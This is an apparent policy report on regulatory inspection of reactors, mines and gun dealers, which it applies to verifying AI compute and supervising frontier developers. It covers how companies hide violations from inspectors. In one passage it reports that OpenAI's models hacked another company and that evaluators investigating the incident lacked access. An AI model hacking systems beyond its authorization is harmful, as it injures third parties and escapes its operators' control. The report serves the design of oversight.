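Because Congress had not fixed the number of most reactor inspections, the NRC could reduce them by a vote of its commissioners. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a staff paper from February, proposed the largest change since the current system began in 2000. The change would cut baseline inspection, the minimum that every operating reactor receives regardless of its record, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245 at a typical site with two reactors, a reduction of 38 percent. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 had required the agency to look for improvements in its inspections, and an executive order of May 2025 had required it to reduce "unnecessary burdens".

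The staff's main argument was that plants had become safer while inspection had hardly changed. Since 2000, the annual number of events that could have led to an accident had fallen by about 60 percent. Sudden reactor shutdowns were about half as common as in the program's first five years. The average number of findings a year above the lowest grade of seriousness had been 70 percent lower since 2015 than before. The staff admitted they could not calculate how many hours of inspection a given safety record requires.

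The plants built up their good record while the NRC was inspecting each site for about 2,000 hours a year, so that record can't show how they will perform under much less inspection. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* also calls the staff's history of the hours somewhat misleading, because they rose to nearly 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012 and then fell again, rather than staying level.

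The commissioners approved most of the plan on March 25. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the memorandum recording their decision, cuts engineering inspections further than the staff had proposed. Teams of engineers had been spending an average of 280 hours a year at each site, looking for hidden faults in design and maintenance. The staff wanted one 175-hour inspection a year, but the commissioners made it one every three years. That averages about 58 hours a year, according to Obadina and Siwy's NRC slides, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. The commissioners also kept a team inspection of how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems, which the staff had wanted to drop. It will now take place every three years instead of every two, with two inspectors instead of four, and adds back about 35 hours a year.

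With both changes, the total is about 1,163 hours, a 42 percent cut. The NRC (2026) still cited a 38 percent cut when it announced the decision the next day. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes would let the agency and the industry "focus on what matters most today."

Crowell and fellow commissioner Matthew Marzano voted for the staff's engineering plan but wanted the inspections to stay annual. Marzano (2026) explained in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* why the number of serious findings is a poor measure of the inspections' value. Engineering inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing, so most of their findings are minor by design. The benefit comes years later, when a pump needed in an emergency starts as it should. Crowell recalled that before Three Mile Island the NRC had been too busy licensing new plants to pay enough attention to the ones already running.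 The agency is again moving staff from inspection to licensing.

The staff paper warned that inspectors may miss long-hidden faults without large teams and, with fewer hours, may be slower to notice that a plant is getting worse. The commissioners ordered a review of the engineering inspections after two years and a broader assessment of the program. They also said the NRC could increase inspection again if safety declined significantly. That is sensible, but if inspectors are slower to notice a decline, the agency will also be slower to reverse the cuts.

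On April 3, the commissioners cut security inspection by about half. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) justifies the cut on the grounds that inspectors should judge a plant's security as a whole instead of checking separate requirements one by one. The law still requires a mock attack at least every three years, so the NRC kept that interval but changed how the exercises work. According to Morgan Lewis, the NRC will run one exercise per inspection until the current cycle ends. After that, the plant's owner will conduct the exercise and the NRC will observe, without supplying the attackers.

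The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) compared the new format to professional wrestling. Lyman writes that between 5 and 10 percent of plants still fail the test each year, and objects that the NRC is handing other security work to resident inspectors who are overloaded and lack the training. His criticism of the mock attacks is stronger, because a company that designs its own test has an incentive to make it easy to pass. Congress had made the same mistake here as with the mines by fixing the number of visits but letting the agency decide what counted as one.

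### The odds of catching a violation

Suppose a company does something forbidden for 30 days, about as long as 10,000 H100 chips would need to train a model above the European threshold. If inspectors come every *T* days and the activity starts at a random point between two visits, the chance that a visit falls within it is 30 divided by *T*. For quarterly visits, about 91 days apart, the chance is 33 percent.

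| Who is inspected | Average time between visits | Chance that a visit falls within the 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Underground mines, at the legal minimum** | 3 months | 33% |
| **Surface mines, at the legal minimum** | 6 months | 16% |
| **Gun dealers, at the legal maximum** | 1 year | 8% |
| **Explosives businesses, fiscal 2025** | 2.7 years | 3% |
| **Gun dealers, pawnbrokers and manufacturers, fiscal 2025** | 8.7 years | 0.9% |
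| **All firearms licensees, fiscal 2025** | 15.1 years | 0.5% |

The table treats each visit as a single day. Longer inspections are more likely to overlap the activity, and a week-long inspection once a year would do so about 10 percent of the time. At a mine under the five-day methane rule, an inspector would certainly arrive during the 30 days, and at a nuclear plant the resident inspectors would be there throughout.

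The table also assumes that the company can't predict the visit. If it can, it will wait until the inspector has left, and the chance of catching it drops to almost nothing. The maximum for gun dealers is harmful because, after a routine inspection, a dealer knows that ATF can't make another for a year. A mine operator never has that assurance, because MSHA can always inspect more often than the minimum.

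An inspector is much more likely to catch an activity that leaves a lasting record. A dealer who sells a rifle off the books will still be one rifle short at the next count, however long that takes. Digital logs work the same way until someone deletes them. If a company has to keep its logs for *R* days after a 30-day job ends, the inspector has 30 + *R* days to arrive. Keeping logs for 90 days gives a yearly inspection a 120 in 365, or 33 percent, chance of catching the job, the same as quarterly inspection without logs. If the company keeps them for a year, a yearly inspection will always find some trace of the job, provided the logs are complete and accurate. Storing logs for longer would cost AI companies much less than quadrupling the number of visits.

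Keeping records doesn't make the next inspection come sooner. After a violation ends, the next inspection is on average half an interval away, which is six weeks if inspections are quarterly, six months if they are yearly, and more than four years for gun dealers, pawnbrokers and manufacturers at ATF's current rate. A late discovery may still be useful for punishing a company or tracing a gun. It is much less useful if the violation was training a dangerous model, because by then the company may have released the model or someone may have stolen its weights.

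### A schedule for data centers

Periodic visits suit data centers fairly well. Chips and power equipment stay in place for years, and most of what an inspector needs to know about past jobs is in the logs. A law could require at least two full inspections a year, one on an unpredictable date in each half, for every building with more than a set number of AI chips. Consecutive visits could be almost a year apart, so operators would have to keep their logs for at least a year.

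In the methane rule, Congress tied the frequency of spot inspections to a measured quantity of gas. It could likewise tie the frequency of data center inspections to computing capacity. A building with enough chips to train a frontier model in a month would get more visits than one that would need several years.

Based on MSHA's record, the statute should also define which data centers are exempt, rather than leave that to the agency, and an operator's report that its chips were idle shouldn't be enough for an exemption. It should count only completed inspections and require the agency to publish failed attempts separately. MSHA inspectors sometimes drive to the last known site of a portable mine and find that it has moved. An AI company can move a job to another data center far more easily than a quarry can move a rock crusher, so inspectors would have to track large jobs across data centers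 as well as visit each one on schedule.

### Continuous supervision of developers

Fixed inspection schedules work poorly for frontier developers because a company may be using a new model internally, including for its own AI research, months before the public hears of it. An inspection timed to the release would come after some of the most dangerous work. If the yearly audit in the July text of the FRONTIER Act took a single day, it would have only an 8 percent chance of overlapping a given month-long activity, so the auditor would rely almost entirely on the company's written records. Under that text, only the largest developers would also have had continuous monitoring.

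Resident inspectors are the obvious model for permanent attention, but supporters of bank-style supervision argue that working on site matters less than being able to demand almost any information, receiving it continuously, and studying one company for long enough to understand it. Large American banks send their supervisors some figures daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people working on each of the eight largest bank groups. Continuous supervision can be done on or off site. Another American bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, tends to post its examiners inside big banks, while British regulators tend to work from their own offices.

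The argument for the bank model is that a supervisor learns about a bank mostly from documents, data and conversations, and the same is true of an AI developer. A reactor, by contrast, has pipes that can leak and pumps that can vibrate, and an inspector has to be on site to notice. Even NRC inspectors will work remotely where documents and interviews are enough, according to the agency's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

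Banking also shows why supervisors need a broad range of information. A company can learn to look good on a fixed set of reports, but this is harder when a supervisor can ask about anything. AI developers are complicated and change quickly, so fixed reports go out of date. Continuous supervision is expensive, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a government could afford a team for each. GovAI, a research organization on AI governance, also recommends continuous assessment. But bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors use agreed measures of risk, and no such measure exists for frontier models, so an AI supervisor could receive daily figures without knowing which ones should cause alarm.

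An inspector on site can learn more than a remote supervisor, who depends on what the company records and chooses to send. The inspector can sit in on the meeting where staff discuss a worrying test result, or notice that a team has started using a model nobody had mentioned. Resident inspectors can also start asking questions within minutes of an incident. The NRC's staff gave similar reasons for keeping two residents at every site when they proposed many other cuts: daily observation, fast response to events and early warning of problems.

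The NRC's results support frequent contact, though they don't prove that inspectors need an office at the plant. NRC staff reviewed ten years of findings from the procedure that covers how plants find and correct their own problems. Of 972 findings, 12 were above the lowest grade of seriousness, and none of those 12 came from the special team inspection held every two years. Inspectors were more likely to find important problems in their daily work or when following up selected issues. But some of those inspectors were visitors from regional offices. Crowell also objected that the special team was instead meant to check whether the plant's whole system for finding problems worked. He wanted people from outside the site to do this because they could judge it more objectively than the resident inspectors.

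For AI, the best arrangement would probably combine the two approaches. Each frontier developer would have its own government team, with access to live information and a few members working at the company. If inspectors examine the weights, they should do so there, since taking a copy away would create another place it could be stolen from. Inspectors from outside the team would visit at least once a year to take a fresh look at the company.

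Inspectors should time their deepest inspections to specific events rather than to the calendar. The NRC now ties one of its radiation inspections to each refueling outage, when workers open the reactor and the risk of exposure is higher. An AI inspectorate could likewise inspect when a developer starts a very large training run and when it first uses the resulting model internally. The developer would have to announce both events in advance, and the permanent team would be well placed to notice if it didn't.

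Developers would probably ask for a yearly limit on visits, as gun dealers did, and they might have real grievances. Longstreth and colleagues describe a 1994 study, paid for by nuclear utilities, in which 41 percent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for refusing its requests. But a limit would protect careless companies as well as unfairly treated ones. A quick appeal process for unreasonable demands would address the grievance directly, and a rule against asking twice for the same document would reduce the burden. Congress could also let the agency lower the minimum once it had published evidence that developers were performing well. An AI inspectorate would start without such evidence, whereas the NRC had 25 years of it before making its cuts.

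## Notice, entry and movement on site

Even with a legal right to enter, an inspector takes time to get from the gate to whatever they have come to see, and a company that knows about the visit can use that time to hide or fix problems. The NRC and MSHA both have rules against warning staff that an inspector has arrived. ATF has no such rule, though it has less need for one.

### Reactors

The NRC's access rule, 10 CFR 50.70, as printed in NRC's *Inspections* (2014), requires a plant's owner to give inspectors a rent-free office on site, with about 250 square feet suggested for a plant with one reactor. The office must have full access to the plant, and people outside must not be able to see in or overhear conversations.

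The owner must also give resident inspectors, and any others whom the NRC's regional head has named as likely to visit, "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Inspectors first have to identify themselves and follow the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. The plant can therefore clear these people in advance without knowing when they will come. AI companies could also clear inspectors in advance, since their guards have good reason to distrust someone they don't know who shows a government badge.

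The comparison with employees came from the industry. When the NRC proposed the rule in 1978, eight of the 26 responses raised concerns about access. *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 and 70* (Davis, 1979), a staff paper written six weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, explains that the NRC reworded the clause as these respondents had recommended. The NRC refused another request tostop inspectors from having unlimited access to proprietary information. Davis answered that federal employees were already legally required to keep such information confidential, and that the NRC checked every inspection report for it before publication.

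In 1988, the NRC proposed banning nuclear plants from announcing the arrival of inspectors. It wanted inspectors to see work as it normally happened, according to its list of planned rules. Silberg (1988), in *Licensee Announcements of Inspectors*, objected on behalf of 12 utilities to this "regulatory muzzle". He argued that a guard would break the rule by truthfully telling a resident inspector that a colleague had arrived. He also argued that plants' security computers listed everyone on site, and that managers needed this information to account for people after an accident. He suggested banning only deliberate announcements across the plant and exempting private conversations. The NRC adopted the ban that October without the exemption. The exemption would have made the rule nearly useless, because one private call to the right foreman is enough to warn workers. The ban lets inspectors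 ask the plant to announce them, so a guard can answer a resident inspector who asks whether a colleague has arrived.

The access clause had the same wording in February 2026. That July, the NRC proposed a rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that would amend the same part of the regulations.

### Gun dealers and explosives businesses

ATF may inspect a gun dealer's premises, including storerooms, only during business hours. Once it has used its one routine inspection for the year, it generally needs a warrant to return to a dealer it suspects. To get one, it must show a federal magistrate judge reasonable cause to believe that the dealer broke the gun law and that evidence is on the premises. Explosives inspections must also take place during business hours, but they have no yearly limit, and ATF can check a licensee's records and stock without a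 warrant.

ATF investigators generally arrive unannounced, but no law forbids them to call ahead, and they sometimes have practical reasons to do so. Some gun dealers work from home or by appointment, and explosives may be kept in locked, unattended storage. Calling ahead does less harm than it would at a mine, because a dealer with a day's warning can tidy the shop and fill in a missing signature but can't easily recover a rifle that left without a record.

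### Mines

The Mine Act forbids advance notice of a safety inspection "to any person", with an exception for some visits by the federal health department to gather information (U.S. Code, *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping*). Miners' right to request an inspection creates another exception. If a miner reports an imminent danger, MSHA must tell the operator at once, and *Prohibition of Advance Notice of § 103(a) Inspections* (Stricklin and Merrifield, 2010) points out that this almost always reveals that an inspector is coming. Otherwise, anyone who gives notice risks a fine of up to $1,000 and six months in prison. MSHA can also fine the company, and the Labor Department can ask a federal court for an injunction.

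The Sixth Circuit's *KenAmerican Resources, Inc. v. United States Secretary of Labor* (2022) shows how a short coded exchange can warn miners of an inspection. In April 2012, MSHA inspectors following up an anonymous complaint arrived at the Paradise No. 9 coal mine in Kentucky during the evening shift and told the dispatcher not to alert anyone underground. Another inspector, Doyle Sparks, was listening in on the mine's phone at a second entrance six miles away. He heard a miner ask, "do we have any company outside?" and the dispatcher reply that he thought so. Sparks asked the miner to identify himself and got no answer. He later testified that miners often used codes like this, such as asking whether it was raining on a day both speakers knew was sunny.

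The trip from the surface to the working areas took about 35 minutes. In that time, Sparks said, a miner could hang a ventilation curtain, bolt the roof and clear away some loose coal. MSHA's citation led to a penalty of $18,742, and the company fought it for ten years, partly on free-speech grounds. It argued that operators should be free to say inspectors were on site as long as they didn't reveal where the inspectors were going. The court replied that miners who knew the mine could estimate how much time they had, and that on days without a warning they would know no inspector was in the mine and could ignore the rules.

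An operator can also refuse entry. MSHA inspectors then cite the operator, set a short deadline and issue an order if the operator misses it. If the operator still refuses, the government goes to court, as it did in *Dewey*. Going to court gives the operator far more than 35 minutes to clean up. But an open refusal draws attention to the mine, so an operator with something to hide may prefer to let the inspector in and quietly phone a warning.

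### Upper Big Branch

On April 5, 2010, methane ignited in the Upper Big Branch coal mine in Montcoal, West Virginia, and set off a coal dust explosion that killed 29 miners. The mine belonged to Performance Coal, a subsidiary of Massey Energy. Mines guard against such explosions by moving enough air to carry methane away, clearing up coal dust and covering what remains with crushed limestone, which keeps it from burning. *Upper Big Branch* (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011), the report by the state governor's investigators, called the disaster "a failure of basic coal mine safety practices".

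When an inspector came through the gate, guards radioed the news to the mine's offices, and staff there phoned it underground. Foremen could then fix violations before the inspector reached them. MSHA's investigation found that this was an established practice.

Massey also kept two sets of books. According to Government Executive's *Mine safety agency offers self-criticism in probe of 2010 disaster* (2011), staff noted hazards in internal production and maintenance reports but left them out of the examination books that federal inspectors read. Massey could legally keep a second set, but leaving hazards out of the official one was a violation. MSHA's coal administrator, Kevin Stricklin, gave three dates on which this had happened, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA*. The company also failed to report several injuries and intimidated miners who might have complained.

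The mine's security chief, Hughie Stover, told investigators that guards didn't warn of inspections, though he had ordered them to do so. In 2011, a jury convicted him of lying and of trying to have security records destroyed, and he received three years in prison. The superintendent, Gary May, pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct MSHA and received 21 months. David Hughart, who had run other Massey operations, admitted conspiring to give warnings there and received 42 months. In 2015, a jury convicted Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate safety standards, a misdemeanor, but acquitted him of the more serious charges. He received a year in prison. For Stover, May and Hughart, prosecutors used general laws against lying and obstruction, which allowed much longer sentences than the six months allowed for giving notice.

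MSHA issued about 500 citations and orders at the mine in 2009 alone. But in an internal review published in March 2012 and based on about 90 interviews, it acknowledged serious failures. International Coal News reported that inspectors had left part of the mine uninspected, overlooked problems with coal dust and ventilation, and not used all their enforcement powers. A computer error had kept the mine off a list of possible repeat offenders due for tougher treatment. A panel of outside experts concluded that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it.

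The warnings don't excuse these failures. A foreman could hang a curtain in half an hour but couldn't make miles of tunnel safe from coal dust, so an inspector who walked the tunnels could have found the dust even if the whole mine knew about the visit.

Sixteen days after the explosion, MSHA began inspections at 57 coal mines with poor records on methane, ventilation, dust or their own safety checks. At two of them, according to Stricklin and Merrifield, inspectors found that the operator had warned miners underground. Other operators may have done so without getting caught. When inspectors got around such warnings, they found conditions that Joseph Main, who ran MSHA, called "just appalling", the Press Herald reported. In some mines, crews had taken down ventilation curtains or were working where they weren't allowed. The National Mining Association considered MSHA's publicity about these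 tactics offensive to the many operators who were trying to comply.

### When surprise works

Surprise works only if the notice is shorter than the time staff would need to change what the inspector sees. Notice runs from the moment someone on site learns of the inspection until the inspector reaches the item to be inspected.

At the Paradise No. 9 coal mine, a warning gave miners 35 minutes of notice (*N*), long enough to hang a missing ventilation curtain before an inspector could check for it. Without a warning, *N* would be a few seconds, too short to hang one. Treating miles of tunnel with limestone takes days, so an inspector could judge the coal dust with or without a warning.

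*C* has to include the time needed to remove traces of the change. A dealer can alter a record book entry in a minute, but the alteration won't fool an inspector who also checks the supplier's copy of the invoice. A reliable record kept elsewhere can therefore make *C* very long, even when the activity itself can stop at once.

Data centers contain things with very different values of *C*. Suppose an operator wanted to hide 10,000 AI chips, installed eight to a server. If a crew needed an hour to disconnect and remove each of the 1,250 servers, ten crews working around the clock would need more than five days. A day's notice would hardly affect the count, so officials could safely use that day to get a warrant or bring in a specialist.

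An operator can stop a job in seconds, faster than any inspector can get through a data center's security. The developer loses little work when a training run is paused, because developers regularly save their progress. A quarterly visit would have a 33 percent chance of catching a forbidden 30-day job, but almost no chance if the operator can stop the job while the inspector is signing in. The inspector would need logs made before the visit and stored where the operator can't rewrite them.

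Unannounced visits can still help test the logs, because an inspector can compare what the machines are doing on arrival with what the log shows. Stopping a large job would also show up on the electricity meter, since 10,000 H100s draw about 7 megawatts at full load. A sudden drop just after an inspector reaches the gate wouldn't prove a violation, because jobs also end for ordinary reasons, but the inspector could ask about it.

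| What the inspector examines | Rough time to change it | What a surprise visit adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of chips** | Days | Little, if notice stays under a day |
| **Guards, locks and staff on duty** | Minutes to hours | A view of normal practice |
| **What staff say about procedures** | Hours | Less time for managers to coach them |
| **Who can open a model's weights** | Minutes | Little without a log of changes |
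| **Jobs in progress** | Seconds | A check on the logs |

An AI inspectorate should save unannounced visits for checking physical security and everyday working practices. It can give short notice before counting chips. For checks on computing jobs and access permissions, spending money on trustworthy logs would do more good than getting inspectors on site faster.

### Escorts, locked areas and other customers' machines

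An escort can keep an inspector from pulling the wrong cable or walking into another customer's area, but also knows where the inspector is heading and can warn others. The Sixth Circuit had this danger in mind when it described a dispatcher telling miners about inspectors' movements in real time.

The Mine Act gives the operator and the miners the right to send a representative with the inspector, but the inspector chooses the route. MSHA can still enforce the law even if no representative was present, so an operator can't avoid a citation by not sending one. An AI inspection law could copy these rules and forbid escorts from telling others the route. At reactors, an inspector with full access needs no escort.

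Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Presence of representatives of licensees and regulated entities, and workers during inspections*, anyone accompanying an NRC inspector may see classified information only if authorized to do so. A workers' representative may enter an area with proprietary information only if the company had already cleared that person to go there. Likewise, the escort for a developer's machines should be someone who already works with them, so that the inspection doesn't expose the machines to anyone new on the company's side.

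Many data centers rent space to several companies, each with its own locked cage, and the building's operator may have no right to open them. An inspector checking one developer's machines usually has no reason to enter another company's cage, but an inspector counting every chip in the building needs access to all of them, because an operator could hide chips behind any door the inspector couldn't open. Congress could let inspectors enter every cage to count hardware without letting them read any customer's data. If the person with the key is hours away, the inspector can wait, as long as someone watches the door.

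### Access like an employee's

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites 10 CFR 50.70, which gives nuclear inspectors access equivalent to that of regular plant employees, as a precedent for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who would work inside AI companies. Regular workers at a reactor need to move around much of the plant, so matching their access gives an inspector broad access too. But a regular employee of an AI company may have no access to a model's weights or to the logs of its safety monitoring. The paper therefore calls for the access given to staff who do similar risk assessments or to senior researchers who study whether models behave as intended. An open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), similarly refers to "highly privileged employees".

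The letter allows exceptions for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties. In 1979 the NRC refused to restrict access to proprietary information, but its reasons apply only partly to AI. A federal employee who leaks trade secrets can go to prison, while an evaluator from a private organization may be bound only by a contract. A reactor's secrets belong mostly to its owner and suppliers, but an AI company may hold the private files of millions of people who never agreed to an inspection. The exception is reasonable if it protects the contents of customers' files and leaves the company's own safety records open.

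An NRC regulation guarantees reactor inspectors' access, while embedded evaluators have so far depended on what the company allows. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators who spent six days at OpenAI this summer, investigating an incident in which its models had hacked another company, couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. Their paper recommends that a company grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with the evaluator. That is weaker than the NRC's rule because the company still decides.

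Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits as one option but prefer evaluators to be there continuously. Staff expect a permanent evaluator to be on site, but they may not know what the evaluator will examine next. A reactor inspector walks into another room, while an evaluator at an AI company usually opens a file or a log, and the company's computers record each access. Silberg's complaint about the security computers applies here too. The company needs those records to catch intruders, so it should be allowed to keep them but required to withhold them from the teams under inspection, just as a reactor's guards may know that an inspector is inside but may not tell the control room.

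## Records and the reconciliation of stock

Once inside, inspectors spend much of their time on records the law requires the business to keep. A record proves little by itself, because the person who wrote it may have made a mistake or lied. Inspectors therefore compare it with something the business can't easily change, such as the stock on the shelves or a supplier's invoice. Accountants call this reconciliation. Of the three agencies, ATF relies on it most.

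### Gun dealers' books

By the end of the next business day after a gun arrives, the dealer must enter its maker, model, serial number, type, caliber and source in the bound book. When the gun leaves, the dealer has seven days to record the date and the buyer. Until then the entry is "open", and the gun should still be in the shop.

ATF investigators match the serial numbers of guns in stock to the entries in a gun shop's book, because comparing totals can hide both missing and unrecorded guns. Suppose the book has 412 open entries and an investigator counts 409 guns. The totals differ by three, but if one of the 409 guns isn't in the book, only 408 match an entry and four are missing.

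The dealer may have sold the four guns properly and forgotten to close the entries. In that case there should be a Form 4473 for each sale to a private buyer. On the form, the dealer fills in the gun's details and the buyer answers questions about eligibility. The dealer then contacts the FBI's background check system or a state equivalent (proposed rule, Federal Register, 2026). If there is no form, someone may have stolen the gun or sold it off the books. The dealer must report a stolen or lost gun to ATF and the local police within 48 hours of discovering the loss.

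At a busy shop, investigators usually read only a sample of the forms. They can also start from the FBI's log of background checks and look for a check that has no matching form. ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), a rule proposed in May, mentions this method. The log is good evidence because the dealer can't edit it. But the FBI deletes the transaction information after about three months. ATF visits dealers, pawnbrokers and manufacturers once every 8.7 years on average, so the log covers about 3 percent of the time between visits.

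In fiscal 2025, investigators recorded 40,763 failures to keep the bound book accurate, complete and up to date, according to ATF's *Fact Sheet*. That is 4.8 per inspection, up from 3.9 in the previous year's edition, ATF's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The average is misleading because one careless shop can add hundreds of failures.

Police use the same records to trace guns they recover. ATF gives the serial number to the manufacturer, who names the wholesaler, who names the dealer. The dealer has 24 hours to find the buyer's name. A trace also checks the dealer's records, because a dealer who can't explain where a gun went has probably broken the record-keeping rules.

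### What Congress won't let ATF do

ATF has to ask one company at a time because Congress bars it from gathering dealers' records in one place. Congress put this ban in ATF's budget every year from fiscal 1979 and made it permanent in fiscal 2012. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 separately bans a registry of guns or their owners. ATF receives a dealer's records only when the business closes without a successor. It holds about 1.3 billion images of such records, which its staff can't search by a person's name. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded in 2016 that this image system was legal, though ATF hadn't always obeyed the ban elsewhere.

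Since 2004, Congress has also barred ATF from making gun dealers count their own stock, so a dealer may not notice a missing gun until an investigator arrives. Explosives businesses, by contrast, must take inventory at least once a year and keep a daily summary for each magazine, the locked structure where they store explosives. By the end of the next business day, staff must record how much of each brand went in, how much came out and how much is left. An investigator can then compare the magazine's contents with the previous day's entry instead of reconstructing years of sales. ATF recorded 703 violations of this rule in fiscal 2025, more than of any other explosives regulation, followed by 90 for unlawful storage.

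In 2026, ATF proposed loosening several gun rules. Since 2022, dealers have had to keep their records until they close. The May proposal would let them discard most records after 20 or 30 years, and ATF would destroy its own files from closed businesses on the same schedule. ATF hopes this will calm fears of a secret registry, and argues that old records matter less and less. About 89 percent of successful traces in fiscal 2024 used records less than 20 years old. But the other 11 percent, which relied on older records, were 49,920 traces, and a 30-year limit would have preserved the records for about 20,500 of them.

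In *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, an article for Everytown, Parsons (2026) points out that ATF justified permanent retention in 2022 by citing cheaper storage and longer-lasting guns. ATF hasn't explained what has changed since. The rule was still a proposal when she wrote in September. Knighton (2026) reports in *House Oversight Hearing on ATF Record Retention Unveils Stunning Facts* that a House committee held a hearing on the subject in November.

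A separate proposal from ATF (2026) would let dealers keep all their records electronically. According to Govly's *ATF Proposed Rule for Electronic Record-Keeping by Federal Firearms Licensees* (2026), the records would have to be complete, searchable, unalterable and secure, and any remote servers would have to be in the United States. ATF also wants background checks to stay valid for two months instead of 30 days. Over five years, its investigators recorded 1,050 sales made after the 30-day limit, 78 percent of them within two months of the check.

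### Mine books and medical files

At an underground coal mine, a certified examiner must check for methane, poor airflow and other hazards in the three hours before each eight-hour period when people will be underground. Someone must examine each working section again during the shift. The examiner writes down the hazards, a mine official countersigns, and the mine keeps the record for at least a year. Federal rules require a secure book "not susceptible to alteration" or an equally secure computer system. These safeguards protect existing entries, but they didn't stop Massey's staff from leaving hazards out of the official books at Upper Big Branch.

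Injury reports are harder to check than entries about coal dust, because an injury may heal before an inspector visits. Operators must send MSHA a report on each injury within ten working days, but MSHA can't find unreported injuries by reading those reports. In 2010, it therefore began asking dozens of mines for a year of medical and personnel records, including doctors' notes, workers' compensation claims and requests for sick leave, to compare with the injury reports.

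Two coal operators, Big Ridge and Peabody Midwest, refused to give the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) files it had demanded to verify injury reports. Some of their miners also objected, because the files contained private medical information. In *Big Ridge v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission* (2013), the Seventh Circuit ruled for MSHA. It rejected the operators' argument that the agency could demand only the records they were required to keep, because the Mine Act also obliges operators to provide other information that the agency reasonably needs. The court found the demand reasonable under the Fourth Amendment and held that the need to verify the reports outweighed the miners' privacy interest.

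The decision matters for AI because an inspector who may read only the required records can do little more than check that they agree with one another. To find a training run that a developer left off its list, an inspector may need invoices, electricity bills or a team's project plans. A law could let inspectors see such documents whenever they are testing a particular required record. It could limit the dates covered and give the developer a chance to object, as *Patel* requires.

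### Problem lists at reactors

Reactor owners must promptly find and correct conditions that could affect safety, and they do this through a corrective action program. A worker who notices a leaking valve or an error in a procedure files a condition report. Managers rank the problem and assign someone to fix it. A plant can produce thousands of these reports a year. Resident inspectors look through the new ones daily and choose some to follow up.

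A nuclear plant usually benefits from reporting a problem. If a violation has little safety significance and the plant has entered it in its corrective action program, the NRC normally records it without issuing a formal notice of violation. A gun dealer gets no such credit, because an error in the bound book is itself the violation. An AI inspectorate could be strict about chip inventories, where mistakes are easy to avoid. Leniency would work better for a developer's list of safety problems, since employees stop adding to a list that gets their company punished.

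The NRC's leniency doesn't extend to lying. Information that an owner gives the agency, or has to keep for it, must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". In 2001, the NRC wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down early and look for cracks in the lid of its reactor vessel. The owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded the agency to wait, partly by overstating how thorough its past inspections had been. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the reactor's coolant. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million, and in 2006 FirstEnergy paid $28 million to avoid prosecution for false statements.

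The plant's own records had contained a warning in a condition report from 2000, which included a photograph of rust-red deposits running down from the lid. NRC inspectors had access to the report but did not pursue it. Reading such reports daily helps only if inspectors can identify the important ones among thousands.

### Three records for AI

Of the things a developer needs, computing power is the easiest to account for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that AI chips are specialized and take up a lot of space, whereas data and algorithms are small enough to copy unnoticed. An inspectorate would need three records:

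- **Chip inventory:** each chip's serial number, model, owner, supplier and location, with the dates it arrived and left.
- **Job log:** each job's owner, chips, start and end times, declared purpose and number of operations.
- **List of training runs:** each large run's total operations, and the jobs and data centers that contributed to it.

The data center's operator would keep the inventory and the job log. The developer would keep the list of runs, because an operator may not know which of its customers' jobs are part of the same run.

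Inspectors could then compare the records with one another and with outside evidence. Every chip that a supplier shipped to the building should appear in the inventory. Every hour of a chip's time should belong to a job, a repair or an idle period, and every large training job should belong to a declared run. Inspectors could also check the listed jobs against the size of the finished model. Training a common type of model takes about six operations per weight for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the listed jobs add up to only 2 × 10²⁵, the developer has left something out.

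The government could hold the chip inventory in a central registry. Ansari thinks building one would take engineering work but no new research, and notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023. The gun registry ban arose from a fear that officials would use a list of owners to confiscate weapons, but that fear hardly applies to companies' processors. Job logs are more sensitive because they can reveal a customer's plans. They should stay at the data center, as a gun dealer's records stay in the shop, and go to the inspectorate only if the operator closes.

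Periodic inspections require a year of logs, but operators should keep the logs of a training run for as long as anyone uses the model, because a model may cause harm years after its training. Similarly, half of the guns that ATF traced to a buyer between 2017 and 2021 turned up more than 1,293 days, or about three and a half years, after their last known sale.

### A worked example

Take a data center with 100,000 H100-class chips. Each has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and the inspector assumes 40 percent utilization, meaning the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. Over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the expected total is:

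100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations

The jobs in the log add up to 8.0 × 10²⁵ operations, which leaves about 2.25 × 10²⁵, or 22 percent, unexplained. That is more than twice the European threshold, and it is what 22,000 of the chips could do in the month.

| Possible explanation | What the inspector could check |
|---|---|
| **Innocent:** chips were idle, broken or in reserve | Repair records and electricity use |
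| **Innocent:** jobs ran at less than 40 percent utilization | The speed of a sample job when run again |
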